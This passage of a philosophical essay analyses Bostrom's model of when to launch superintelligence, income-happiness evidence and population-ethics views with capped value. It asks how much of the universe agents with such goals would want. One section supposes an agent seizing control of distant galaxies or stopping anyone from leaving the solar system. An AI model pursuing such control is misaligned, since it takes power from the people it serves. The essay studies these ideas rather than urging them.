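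Bostrom used the same figure for daily deaths in his 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence, and compared the launch to risky surgery for someone with a fatal illness. The simplest model in the paper offers a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy whenever

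(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means whenever x is below about 97 per cent. If medicine could add only 20 years, the cut-off would fall to 33 per cent.

Measured in years of life, the goal has a break-even probability of about 3 per cent, since 40 years for certain are as good as a 3 per cent chance of 1,400. The same goal can have a break-even probability of 99 per cent for galaxies, because existing people have a great deal to gain from living longer but could do so on a tiny share of the Sun's power.

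Binder (2021) found a similar contrast in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. He was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and concluded that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to gamble even more.

### How long to wait

The choice between now and never leaves out the most sensible option, waiting while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's next model, safety work removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year, while everyone has a 2.5 per cent annual chance of dying, which corresponds to a remaining life expectancy of 40 years.

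Suppose the risk is now 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of itself each year. Waiting a year raises the chance that the launch succeeds by about 5 percentage points. The cost is a 2.5 per cent chance of dying first, which matters only if the launch would have worked, so it comes to about 1.25 points. It is worth waiting. Once the risk is down to 10 per cent, another year gains 1 point and costs 2.25, so the launch should already have happened. In general, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

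p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate at which the risk declines. If the risk is already below that level, the best plan is to launch at once.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
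| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table gives 14.3 years where this one has 31. A reader who rebuilt the model pointed out the mistake, and his formula confirms the longer wait.)

Most of the waits are short, either because safety improves fast and the work is soon done, or because it improves so slowly that waiting adds too little safety to be worthwhile. The waits are longest when the initial risk is high and progress is slow but still useful.

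The model probably overstates the harm of waiting. Its constant 2.5 per cent death rate gives the right average lifespan, but most people die in old age, and the death rate today is 0.8 per cent. With the lower figure, an agent facing a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year should wait about 11 years instead of 8 months. The best wait would be somewhat shorter than 11 years, because a fixed group of people gets older and its death rate rises, but the harm from the first few years of delay is still about a third of what the model assumes.

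In Bostrom's more elaborate model, the pace of safety research changes over time. Before a superintelligent system exists, researchers have to work on weaker ones. Once it exists, they can test it directly and perhaps get its help, so he expects rapid progress for weeks or months, then about a year of slower gains, then diminishing returns. The best plan is often to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. If the system's risk is unknown, testing it repeatedly and launching when the results are good enough is better than fixing a launch date in advance.

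Rerunning Bostrom's basic model each year for whoever is then alive would not postpone the launch forever, though a commenter on his post objected that it would. The level of risk at which to launch depends only on the death rates and the speed of safety progress, so a year later the recommended wait is a year shorter. Bostrom does mention a more realistic way for delay to become permanent. If the people in charge are always neither very old nor very sick, each new group may have its own reasons to wait a few more decades.

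### Launching is not settling

The model addresses when to launch superintelligence, not when to settle space. The 1,400 years come from better medicine, and nothing in the model requires a second star.

Its reasoning does carry over to any project that existing people need to stay alive. Some of them die during each year of delay, so waiting is worthwhile only as long as the project is getting safer fast enough to outweigh those deaths. If people needed the resources of other stars to survive, the same calculation would apply to sending the ships.

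But once the launch has succeeded and everyone has 199 units, settling the rest of the universe could add at most 1 per cent to their welfare in the toy model. Their yearly risk of death has also fallen to 0.07 per cent. They then have almost no reason to hurry, and even a slight danger to existing people would be a good reason not to expand further.

The person-affecting view favours launching AI quickly because existing people are dying, so medical progress before the launch could remove the reason to hurry. Bostrom considers a treatment that is sure to slow age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then carry no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now. He also told a commenter that if people could somehow become safe individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious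 pace.

### What people would want for themselves

Many of the paper's critics object to its narrow idea of what is good for existing people. In a comment on the post, the researcher Jan Kulveit said that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end, and that counting years of healthy life leaves this out. Haggstrom adds in *Full speed ahead!* that most people wouldn't accept a 95 per cent risk of being killed in 2030, or even a 1 per cent risk, for the chance to live to 1,000. He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

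Bostrom does discuss people's concern for one another. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but the young may want an earlier one for their parents' and grandparents' sake, and he expects these preferences to roughly cancel out. This is plausible for love within families. It doesn't cover people's wish for humanity to continue, which he acknowledges but leaves for a separate analysis.

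That wish could make a large difference. The reader who rebuilt the model asked what would happen if people gave up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the initial risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. Anyone who cares even moderately about future generations would surely accept that trade.

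Another commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim hope of immortality. This is less convincing, because the model requires at least a 3 per cent chance of success, which medieval alchemy could not offer. But on this view, any generation that did have such a chance should have taken it, even at a 96 per cent risk that no later generations would exist.

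Bostrom replied to his critics that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. He sees it as one component of a more plausible ethics, worth working out separately, and thinks governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people. Haggstrom calls the paper's stated limits a "deniability clause" and says Bostrom should take responsibility for what he chooses to publish first. This complaint has some force as a concern about how policymakers might use the paper, but it doesn't affect what an agent with this goal would do, and the model's narrowness makes that question easier to study.

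### Killing most people to save a few

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the model's risk can also stand for the expected fraction of people the launch kills. A commenter imagined that someone could give 3 per cent of humanity 1,400 more years each by killing the other 97 per cent. The survivors would have 336 billion years of life between them, compared with 320 billion if everybody lived out their remaining 40. Under the simple model, the killing is therefore better than doing nothing, and exactly as good as taking a 97 per cent risk of killing everyone. If you give any weight to future people, risking everyone is worse, because the massacre leaves survivors who can have children.

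Bostrom replied that the simple model was meant to show only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. His later models give extra years less weight in a life that is already long. With the curvature he takes from health economics, and no discounting, the cut-off falls from 97 per cent to about 93. But the massacre and the gamble still get the same score, so this doesn't separate them. His other replies are stronger. He argues that killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance isn't, and that a lottery that leaves some people dead and others with 1,400 years is very unequal. An agent that cared only about the sum of welfare would ignore both reasons.

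The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a short commentary, counts this among the paper's biggest weaknesses. The objection applies even if only existing people matter, since they could suffer a fate worse than death. If a failed launch gave everyone 1,400 years of life as bad as the years after a successful launch would be good, the simple model's cut-off would drop from 97 per cent to just under 49 per cent. If only a tenth of failures were like that and the rest killed everyone, the cut-off would be about 88 per cent.

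## How much welfare one mind can draw from more resources

In the toy model, a person-affecting agent has 99 per cent of what it could want once every living person has 199 units of resources. This result depends on the assumption that no mind can have welfare above 10, as does the modest appetite of an average-welfare agent when few other lives exist. A total-welfare agent's appetite hardly depends on that assumption, because once the agent has done all it can for one mind, it can make another.

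The table compares three welfare curves to show how much the assumption matters. On all three, a mind with one unit of resources has zero welfare. The first is the toy model's curve. On the second, welfare is the natural logarithm of resources, so every doubling adds the same amount. On the third, welfare is r − 1, so every unit adds the same amount. The table gives break-even probabilities for an agent that serves 8 billion existing people and can gamble what they have for all the starlight in the reachable universe. If it loses, everyone drops to one unit.

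| Welfare of one mind | 199 units each, against everything | The Sun's whole output, against everything |
|---|---|---|
| Levels off at 10 | 99% | All but 1 in 25 trillion |
| Logarithm of resources | 7% | 41% |
| Proportional to resources above one unit | 4 in 10^32 | 1 in 10^20 |

The average view gives the same figures if those 8 billion people are the only ones who ever live. The total view gives roughly the bottom row's figures whichever curve is right. On the logarithmic curve, a total-view agent would make minds with 2.72 units of resources each, and doubling its resources would still double the number of minds.

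Diminishing returns alone therefore don't make an agent easy to satisfy. Returns on the logarithmic curve diminish quickly, but the agent would still risk 199 units per person for a one in ten chance of getting all the resources.

### What money does for people

The best evidence about real minds comes from surveys of income and happiness. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton analysed 450,000 responses to an American survey and concluded that day-to-day happiness stops rising with income at about $75,000 a year. *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) found no such plateau. The study collected 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults, whose smartphones prompted them at random moments to rate how they felt. Well-being rose by 0.109 standard deviations for each unit of the natural logarithm of household income up to $80,000,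 and by 0.110 above that. Doubling household income therefore went with a rise of about 0.08 standard deviations for both low and high earners.

The two sides then reanalysed the smartphone data together in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023). They found that happiness plateaued above $100,000 only among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent of people. Among the happiest 30 per cent, it rose more steeply above that income. The 2010 survey had asked yes-or-no questions, and most people gave the happiest possible answers, so it couldn't distinguish contented people from very happy ones.

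This didn't end the dispute. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, used the same data with the best-fitting threshold and found that well-being is flat above about $200,000. But that model lets well-being jump at the threshold, and a small pay rise is unlikely to cause such a jump. Derlin, Keldenich and Knabe (2026), in *Connecting the dots*, used a model without jumps and found that well-being keeps rising past $200,000. Their best-fitting threshold was $500,000, with only one income band above it.

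*Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* (Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) analysed surveys of more than a million people, using algorithms that don't assume any particular shape for the curve relating income to life satisfaction. Life satisfaction levelled off at household incomes of about £40,000 in Britain and €50,000 in Germany, after adjusting for household size. It didn't level off in the United States, but the top income band there started at only $100,000.

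*Money and Happiness* (Killingsworth, 2024) compared ordinary earners with two wealthy groups of 49 and 2,129 people, and found that the wealthy groups were clearly happier than people earning over $500,000. On a seven-point scale of life satisfaction, people on low incomes averaged just above 4 and the wealthiest close to 6, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires*. These are correlations, and cheerful people may earn more, so lotteries are a better test of cause and effect. *Long–Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well–Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) found that large prizes made Swedish winners more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, though the effect on their happiness was smaller.

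For an agent deciding whether to gamble for galaxies, the dispute is about whether the top or the middle row of the table is more accurate. *The Price of Happiness* (Killingsworth, 2024) explains that on a logarithmic curve, a 10 per cent raise goes with the same gain in happiness at any income, and the gains never quite stop. None of these studies suggests that average happiness rises in proportion to income. The gains are also small. Median happiness differs by about 5 points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000, and Kahneman and Deaton found that a fourfold difference in income matters less than a third as much as a headache.

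None of these curves can be safely extrapolated to the resources of the reachable universe. Sharing out all its starlight would multiply each person's present power use by about 3 × 10^33. If energy affected welfare as income does, with each seventeenfold increase adding 5 points, everyone would gain 137 points on a scale that ends at 100. Either the gain from each seventeenfold increase shrinks at some point, or welfare can rise beyond what the scale can record, and we can't determine which from surveys.

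How much welfare a person can draw from more resources also depends on how money helps them. In Killingsworth's smartphone study, a sense of control over one's life accounted for 74 per cent of the link between income and momentary well-being, and nobody can be more than fully in control. Some of the benefit may also come from having more than other people. *Economic development and emotional well-being* gives this as one explanation for why average life satisfaction in the United States showed no clear upward trend despite decades of growth. If that is right, giving everyone a galaxy would not increase this part of the benefit.

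Bostrom remarked in *Astronomical Waste* that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people of much more modest means. But Gates can't yet buy some things that might make him much better off, such as a second century of healthy life.

### What energy might buy

Bostrom himself thought in 2003 that extra years of healthy life and greater mental powers need not lose their value quickly. MacAskill goes further, suggesting that welfare might be proportional to happy years lived. This would put an agent in the bottom row of the table if resources could add happy years without limit.

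People don't seem to value their own years quite like that. Bostrom observes in his 2026 paper on superintelligence that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. He uses a figure from health economics which implies that the value of a life grows as its length to the power 0.74. Gambling one's life to double its length is then worthwhile only with a better than 60 per cent chance of winning. But the same formula makes a life a million times longer worth about 28,000 times as much, so a 1 in 28,000 chance of it would be as good as the life a person already has. That is still a huge appetite, though it requires extrapolating from evidence about human lifespans about as far as one would have to extrapolate from the income studies.

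One doubt is that a very long life would get boring. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that digital minds could be designed not to get bored. This would help if the thousandth sunset adds less to a life because it feels worse than the first, but not if it adds less even when it feels just as good.

They also argue that pleasure could be much more intense than it is for us. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them nearly as much, so evolution favored extreme pain more than extreme pleasure. A designed mind might feel pleasure as intense as our worst suffering. This is speculative, and if it only raises the maximum without changing the shape of the curve, it doesn't change the appetite for resources.

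Running a mind faster is more promising. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think thousands or perhaps millions of times faster than humans, and that at first doubling the speed would take about twice the hardware. They argue that if a year of fast thought contains a thousand years of experience, it should count as a thousand years of life. An existing person who became a digital mind could therefore gain life nearly in proportion to the hardware used, until the hardware approached its physical limits. This matters to a person-affecting agent, which has no use for the extra minds that the same hardware could run.

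*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the original paper doesn't distinguish between one mind that gains enormously and many minds that gain enormously between them. The criticism is fair, and the distinction is crucial here. If digital minds take few resources to copy and sustain, that helps an agent that wants more minds, but it doesn't show that any one mind can keep benefiting from more resources.

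High efficiency can even reduce the appetite for resources. One of the paper's examples is a mind whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist. If welfare consists of getting what you want, that mind is already as well off as it can be, so another galaxy would not increase its welfare.

### How large one mind can be

If each of 8 billion people used a gigawatt, the output of a large power station, together they would use 8 × 10^18 watts. That is about one part in 48 million of the Sun's output of 3.83 × 10^26 watts. On Bostrom's estimates of the computing power of a star and of a human brain, a gigawatt would run a mind 26 million times as powerful as a human one.

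Better engineering could get more computation from the same gigawatt. Those estimates imply about 4 × 10^−16 joules per operation. Landauer's limit, the theoretical minimum energy for erasing one bit, is about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. If each operation erases a single bit, the limit allows a 100,000-fold increase in computation without more power.

Signal delay limits how large a mind can usefully get. A thought that involves the whole mind can't finish until a signal has crossed it. Light crosses the Earth in about a twentieth of a second, the Earth's orbit in 17 minutes and the Milky Way in roughly 100,000 years. If a human brain completes about ten such thoughts a second, a mind as wide as the Earth could keep up with us, but one as wide as the galaxy would need ten trillion years to complete as many thoughts as we do in four months.

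Fast minds have to be even smaller. One that ran a million times faster than a human brain would have to fit within about 30 metres. If it used a gigawatt and lost heat only by radiation, its surface would reach about 1,300°C.

An agent could let the parts of a galaxy-sized mind think separately and communicate every few hundred thousand years, but that seems more like a civilisation than a person. The distinction wouldn't matter to a total-view agent. For an agent trying to benefit one mind, power soon stops being the constraint, and it would mainly use more stars to make the mind last longer.

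### Outliving the Sun

The Sun will shine for roughly another five billion years. Anyone who wants to live longer than that needs another source of energy, even if they use only a tiny part of the Sun's output. The smallest red dwarfs, the dimmest ordinary stars, burn for trillions of years, and just one of them would produce thousands of times the power needed to give 8 billion people a gigawatt each.

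Having 10^22 stars doesn't in itself make anyone's life longer, because the stars all burn at the same time. To outlast them, an agent would have to collect hydrogen before it burned, or store the energy the stars released, and use the supply slowly. If all the energy the Sun has yet to emit could be stored, 8 billion people could use a gigawatt each for 2.4 × 10^17 years, which is 48 million times the Sun's remaining life.

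If fuel can be stored, twice as much of it allows a mind to live twice as long. If welfare is proportional to years lived, a person-affecting goal then becomes linear in resources, like the total view. The agent would have to bring the fuel home, since the expansion of space will eventually cut off contact with distant galaxies.

People would also have to avoid fatal accidents for all that time. Even at the low death rate implied by Bostrom's 1,400-year life expectancy, a person's chance of living 100,000 years is about 1 in 10^31. He mentions periodic backup copies of uploaded minds as one way to live vastly longer.

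### Whether it is still the same person

A backup helps a person-affecting agent only if the mind it restores is the person who died. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or another instance of the original. If the copy is a new person, restoring the backup creates another happy person, which has no value on this view.

Even a mind that avoids accidents may not remain the same person. The philosopher David Lewis imagined a Methuselah whose new memories replace the old, so that when he dies at 969 he remembers hardly anything from more than about 130 years before. His opinions and character change as much as his memories. He is still the same person as the boy he once was if that takes only an unbroken chain of overlapping memories, which could last longer than the Sun, but not if it takes direct links, such as remembering his childhood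 or still caring about the same things.

Parfit thought that direct psychological links between a person's present and future selves matter more than the chain of overlapping links that joins them, and that direct links come in degrees. Suppose a person's stake in her own future halves every 1,000 years as these links weaken. An endless life of constant quality is then worth about as much to her as 1,440 years counted at full weight. She gets 99.9 per cent of that value in the first 10,000 years, so an agent acting for her would have no use for the energy of a second star.

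A bigger mind could keep all its memories, but a human past would be a tiny part of a mind 26 million times as powerful as ours. Shulman and Bostrom warn that radical changes to a human psyche risk destroying the person's identity. But adults remember almost nothing of being two, and we don't conclude that toddlers have no stake in growing up. Slow enough growth might therefore preserve what matters, though it is hard to be confident about this over a billion years.

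If the person doesn't survive, a person-affecting agent with a fixed list of people has no reason to spend resources on the later years. An agent that adds new people to its list would look after the successor once she existed, but it wouldn't take risks today to gain resources that only she could use.

On the average view, it doesn't matter whether any existing person survives, so an average-view agent could build an enormous mind from scratch and give it everything. The number of lives does matter, though. If a billion-year life is really a million people in succession, each living 1,000 years, its length does nothing to raise the average. The agent would need to design a mind whose memories and concerns stayed stable enough to count as one life throughout. The agent could choose that design freely, whereas a person-affecting agent has to start with the people who already exist.

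## Goals that put a ceiling on value

A total-view agent can always make another mind, but a limit on the combined value of all minds might restrain it. The main attraction of such a limit is that it would also stop tiny chances of enormous worlds from outweighing every certain good. The aim is to count more good lives as better without letting their total value grow forever. Whether an agent with this goal would want the resources of whole galaxies depends on how high the limit is and what it covers.

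### Extra lives that count for less

If only ten people will ever live, adding another good life seems to matter more than it would if there were already a hundred billion. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, set out principles that capture this thought, and philosophers call the resulting theories variable value views. The usual formula multiplies average welfare by a function of the number of lives, n:

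V = average welfare × g(n)

The function g rises with n, but less and less steeply, and never passes a ceiling. While n is small, g is nearly a straight line through zero, so V is roughly proportional to total welfare. Once g is almost flat, V depends almost entirely on average welfare. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, explains how this blocks the Repugnant Conclusion. Lives at a barely positive welfare ε can never be worth more than ε times the ceiling of g, however many there are. But the formula shares a fault with the average view, since adding a few miserable lives can be better than adding many good but below-average ones.

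A simple choice is g(n) = n/(n + K), which reaches half its ceiling at K lives. V is then total welfare divided by n + K, which is what the average view would give if there were K extra lives at welfare zero. The earlier results about background populations therefore apply here too. If K is a trillion and nobody else exists, an agent in the toy model achieves 99 per cent of the attainable value with one five-millionth of the Sun's output.

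Real background lives increase the goal's appetite for resources. If there are Z of them, all neutral, the goal stays roughly linear as long as the new lives are far fewer than Z + K. An agent with this goal is therefore at least as hard to satisfy as an average-view agent in the same universe. Tarsney and Thomas prove that, as the background grows, variable value views in general converge with the same critical-level view as the average view does. No single background size is large enough for all of these views, because g can be designed to stay nearly straight over any range.

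Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, start from the modest judgement that a happy professor's existence today doesn't make the world worse, even if the future is vast and its people are much better off. This judgement holds only if g bends very slowly. In their example, 1.3 trillion people at 1 per cent of a very high welfare level are then better than ten billion people at that level. On the total view, the threshold is one trillion, so the variable value view hardly escapes the kind of conclusion it was meant to avoid.

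A goal can be close to the total view on that scale even if galaxies would do little to advance it. The function 1 − e^(−n/α) fits their figures if α is about 2.35 trillion lives. In the toy model with no background population, an agent with that goal would achieve 99 per cent of the attainable value using less than one hundred-millionth of the Sun's output.

The answer changes if the judgement about the professor has to hold in much larger populations. With g(n) = n/(n + K), adding a life half as good as the average improves the world only while there are fewer than K people. If adding that life should still improve a civilisation that fills the reachable universe, K must be at least as large as that civilisation's population. With K at that minimum, a guaranteed Milky Way is as good as a 1 in 10 billion chance of the whole reachable universe, which is close to the total view's 1 in 20 billion.

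One unusual view in this family stays easy to satisfy whatever the background population. The philosopher Theodore Sider proposed ranking good lives from best to worst and giving each a fixed fraction, say 99 per cent, of the weight of the one above. This reverses geometric rank-discounting, so a few hundred lives again carry nearly all the possible weight. An agent that can make lives better than any in the background puts its own at the top of the ranking, so a large background doesn't make the goal linear. But the view perversely favours inequality. If Jim has welfare 100 and Bob has 20, their combined score is 119.8, and sharing equally at 60 each lowers it to 119.4. Sider offered the view only to show that such a theory was possible.

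### A ceiling on the whole universe

A ceiling could instead apply to the total value of everything that exists anywhere. Forethought argues that such a goal is linear in practice. The universe is so large that it very probably contains vast numbers of other civilisations, so humanity can change the total value only slightly, and any smooth curve is approximately straight over a small enough range.

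This argument also requires the stretch to be short compared with the distance over which the curve bends. A stretch can be a small share of the total without meeting this condition. On the curve 1 − e^(−x/B), for example, whatever exists elsewhere multiplies every gain by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the break-even probability. The AI system that would choose $394 over a gamble for unlimited wealth has a curve of this kind, and it would make the same choice with a billion dollars already in the bank.

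Suppose again that there are 153 other regions as large as ours, each full of good lives. The table shows what chance of getting the whole reachable universe would be as good as getting half of it for certain. B is the number of full regions over which the curve bends.

| Curve | B = 153 regions | B = one hundredth of a region |
|---|---|---|
| x/(x + B) | 50.08% | 50.16% |
| 1 − e^(−x/B) | 50.08% | Almost 100% |

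If the ceiling is high enough to leave room for a universe full of civilisations, both curves are nearly straight across our share. If the ceiling is low, the value of extra resources depends on the shape of the curve. It would be strange to want a ceiling so low that distant aliens have already almost reached it, so Forethought's conclusion seems right for the most natural versions of the view.

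With a low ceiling, even the first curve gives a linear goal only if the agent is sure that the aliens exist. If the agent thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is alone, that possibility dominates its decisions, as it did for the average view, because its actions would change the value of an otherwise empty universe far more than the value of one with aliens. Half the reachable universe is then as good to the agent as a 99 per cent chance of all of it.

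### A ceiling on what we add

A goal with a ceiling on value is reliably easy to satisfy only if the ceiling is low and applies to the difference that our own civilisation makes, whatever exists elsewhere. Most people who find a ceiling attractive would want a low one, because they think Forethought's common-sense utopia of a hundred billion happy people would already have a large part of the value of the best possible future.

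Suppose one utopia is worth half the ceiling, and x utopias are worth x/(x + 1) of it. Ninety-nine utopias are then worth 99 per cent of the ceiling. At 199 units of resources per person in the toy model, they would need about one 200-millionth of the Sun's output. An agent with this goal could therefore do nearly everything it wanted within the solar system.

Forethought objects that such views violate stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. One option adds 5 either way, so the universe ends up worth 5 or 15. Another adds 16 if the rest is worth 0 and nothing if it is worth 10, so the universe ends up worth 16 or 10. The second option dominates the first, since 10 beats 5 and 16 beats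 15. But an agent that applies x/(x + 1) to its own contribution prefers the first, because its expected score is 0.83 and the second's is 0.47.

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) shows that combining risk aversion with a wish to make a difference can also lead a group to defeat its own ends. Suppose a million civilisations each choose between one common-sense utopia for certain and a 50 per cent chance of a thousand. On the same curve, the safe option scores 0.5 and the gamble 0.4995, so they all choose the safe option and create a million utopias. If they had all gambled, they would almost certainly have created about 500 million. A goal that prefers the first result is hard to describe as a concern for how well lives go.

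Measuring the difference an action makes also requires a baseline to compare it with. In *Better difference-making views*, St Jules (2024) is sympathetic to this kind of caution but objects that it privileges a default option and may favour inaction, because almost any action could backfire.

An agent's appetite for resources also depends on the default with which it compares outcomes. If the default is always a world in which humanity died out today, all the agent's gains count towards one ceiling, and the hundredth utopia adds only about 0.0001 of that ceiling. If the agent instead measures only what each new decision adds, the hundredth utopia is worth half the ceiling, just as the first was. That agent would never stop expanding, although it would take few risks to do so.

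### One part in 10^22

So far the difference has included only good things. A civilisation that spreads across galaxies will probably also do some harm, and there are two ways to account for harm when value has a ceiling. Joint capping subtracts the bad from the good and applies the curve to the result. Separate capping applies a curve to each and then subtracts.

Suppose one option has ten units of good and one of bad, and another has five units of good and none of bad. On the curve x/(x + 1), the first option scores 0.9 under joint capping and the second scores 0.83. Under separate capping, the first scores only 0.41, because the tenth unit of good adds very little while the first unit of bad subtracts half the ceiling.

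At cosmic scale the contrast is extreme. Suppose one star's worth of good has half the maximum possible value, and harm is capped in the same way. If a civilisation uses 10^22 stars well, except for one star's worth of resources that it uses to cause harm, it achieves about half the attainable value under separate capping. With nine stars' worth of harm, it achieves about a tenth. Many people think that the worst things are worse than the best things are good, and that harm has no upper limit. Either belief makes the goal even stricter.

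Joint capping is far more forgiving, but has what Forethought calls a scale-tipping problem. If suffering and happiness exactly cancelled out across millions of galaxies, adding a common-sense utopia around one more star would turn a future no better than extinction into a near-best one. Forethought finds this implausible and thinks separate capping is the more natural way to combine good and bad. The example does seem implausible, but separate capping, which treats one bad star among 10^22 as a catastrophe, isn't much easier to believe.

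The choice greatly affects the agent's appetite for resources. Under separate caps, an agent soon has little good left to add, so filling another galaxy with happy people is worth almost nothing to it, but preventing harm there could still be worth a great deal.

Suppose others from our civilisation will settle every reachable star and will put b stars' worth of resources, spread evenly, to bad use. Their good lives count too, so the good is already at its ceiling. If the agent can prevent all the harm in any region it controls, then controlling half the reachable universe for certain is as good as a 1/(b + 2) chance of controlling it all. That chance is 1 in 3 when b is 1 and 1 in 100 when b is 98, compared with 1 in 2 on the total view. When harm is capped, preventing the last star's worth of bad use matters more than preventing the ones before it, so preventing the harm in only half the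 universe hardly helps. If harm has no cap, the chance is 1 in 2 again.

An agent whose goal puts a low ceiling on good can therefore want control of distant galaxies more than an agent that holds the total view. It doesn't need to build anything there, because an empty galaxy would suit it as well as a well-run one. It might prefer to stop anyone from leaving the solar system, if that were easier than supervising 20 billion galaxies.

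Under joint capping, the agent could let others do some harm as long as the good outweighed it. It would want more resources only if the harm outweighed the good, and it would then need enough to make up the difference.

### A ceiling set by variety

All these ceilings look rather arbitrary. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill that came out of joint work with Tarsney, tries to justify a ceiling. On this view, value is limited because there are only so many different kinds of good experience.

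MacAskill begins with what he calls the monoculture problem, which compares two worlds with equally vast populations. In the first, people lead excellent lives that differ in almost every way. In the second, everyone is an exact copy of the happiest person in the first. Most people would prefer the first world, but the total, average and prioritarian views all favour the second. This is hard to avoid if welfare levels are all that matter, because raising everyone in the varied world to the level of its happiest member would be an improvement, and the result would have the same welfare levels as the world of copies.

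One objection is that variety may only seem valuable because uniform societies tend to be unhappy. MacAskill replies by asking whether, if you could live for an extraordinarily long time, you would relive the best possible experience over and over or have many different wonderful ones. He thinks most people would choose variety even if they were guaranteed never to get bored. That is decent evidence about what people want for themselves, but weaker evidence about the value of a world, since no copy in the second world has to live more than one life.

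The Saturation View represents every possible kind of experience as a point on a colour wheel, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience lights up its own point and a small area around it. The brighter an area already is, the less the next experience there adds, and no area can exceed a fixed maximum brightness. The value of a world is the brightness of the whole wheel, minus the brightness of a matching wheel for bad experiences.

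MacAskill illustrates this with a grid of nine cells. Welfare of most kinds spreads equally over a cell and its neighbours, and a cell that receives x units has brightness x/(x + 1). If 18 units of welfare go to one kind on the edge of the grid, six cells receive three units each, for a total value of 4.5. If the same 18 units are divided equally among the four edge kinds, the value is 5.9. No amount of a single edge kind can raise the value above 6, while a varied world can approach 9. MacAskill also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by assuming that barely good experiences can light up only a small part of the wheel. He admits that he assumes this partly because the Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant.

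### How many kinds of experience there are

How much of the universe it would take to fulfil this goal depends on how many kinds of life or experience are possible and how many near-copies it takes to saturate each kind. MacAskill suggests, as an illustration rather than an estimate, that getting close to the maximum value would take trillions of trillions of kinds, and that half saturating one kind might take trillions of trillions of trillions of near-copies. If each "trillions" means one trillion, that is 10^24 kinds with 10^36 copies each, so half the maximum value would take 10^60 good things, spread evenly across the kinds.

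If a goal's value follows the curve x/(x + 1), where x is the number of things it counts divided by 10^60, the agent's appetite for resources depends on what those things are. Bostrom estimated that the resources a civilisation might reach could support at least 10^58 human lives. If the goal counts whole lives, its value is almost linear in resources, and having half of them for certain is as good as a 50.2 per cent chance of having them all. If it counts one-second experiences, the same lives contain about 3 × 10^67 of them. About 63,000 galaxies would then provide 99 per cent of the attainable value, and the agent would have little use for the other 20 billion.

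MacAskill leans towards counting experiences. If whole lives counted, the view would favour helping people with unusual lives over worse-off people whose lives resemble many others.

Variety could also be far greater than these numbers suggest. If experiences differed in 225 independent yes-or-no features, there would be about 5 × 10^67 combinations, more than the universe has room for on Bostrom's figure. But two experiences that differ in only one feature may be near-duplicates, so the goal's appetite for resources depends on how different two experiences have to be before the second counts as new. The theory doesn't set this threshold. Someone who chose it according to how easily they thought the goal should be satisfied could get almost any appetite.

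The shape of the curve matters too. MacAskill also considers a curve that stays straight to within about one part in 10,000 until it is halfway to the maximum. Up to that point, an agent with that goal would take the same gambles for galaxies as a total-view agent. Whatever the curve's shape, the agent would never fill the universe with copies of the most efficient mind.

Aliens and past animals affect this goal only if their experiences resemble the ones the agent could create. But in an infinite universe, others may already have had enough good experiences of every kind to reach the ceiling on value. On the simplest version of the view, nothing the agent did could then add value. MacAskill prefers a version that uses infinitesimal numbers, so that another good experience always adds something. If value follows the curve x/(x + 1), these gains are proportional to the number of experiences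 added, which makes the goal linear again.

### When suffering saturates

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view comes from highly negative worlds, where it faces what he calls the problem of cheap suffering. If suffering saturates as happiness does, adding more of the same kind makes hardly any difference once there is enough of it. Creating a trillion more lives of torment along with a single barely good one could then count as an improvement.

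He replies that every view that limits how bad things can get faces a similar problem if it also ranks gambles by expected value. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or already full of suffering. An act would add one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it is full. If the limit on badness is low enough, such a view implies that you should do it. Setting the limit astronomically high makes such cases rare but doesn't remove them.

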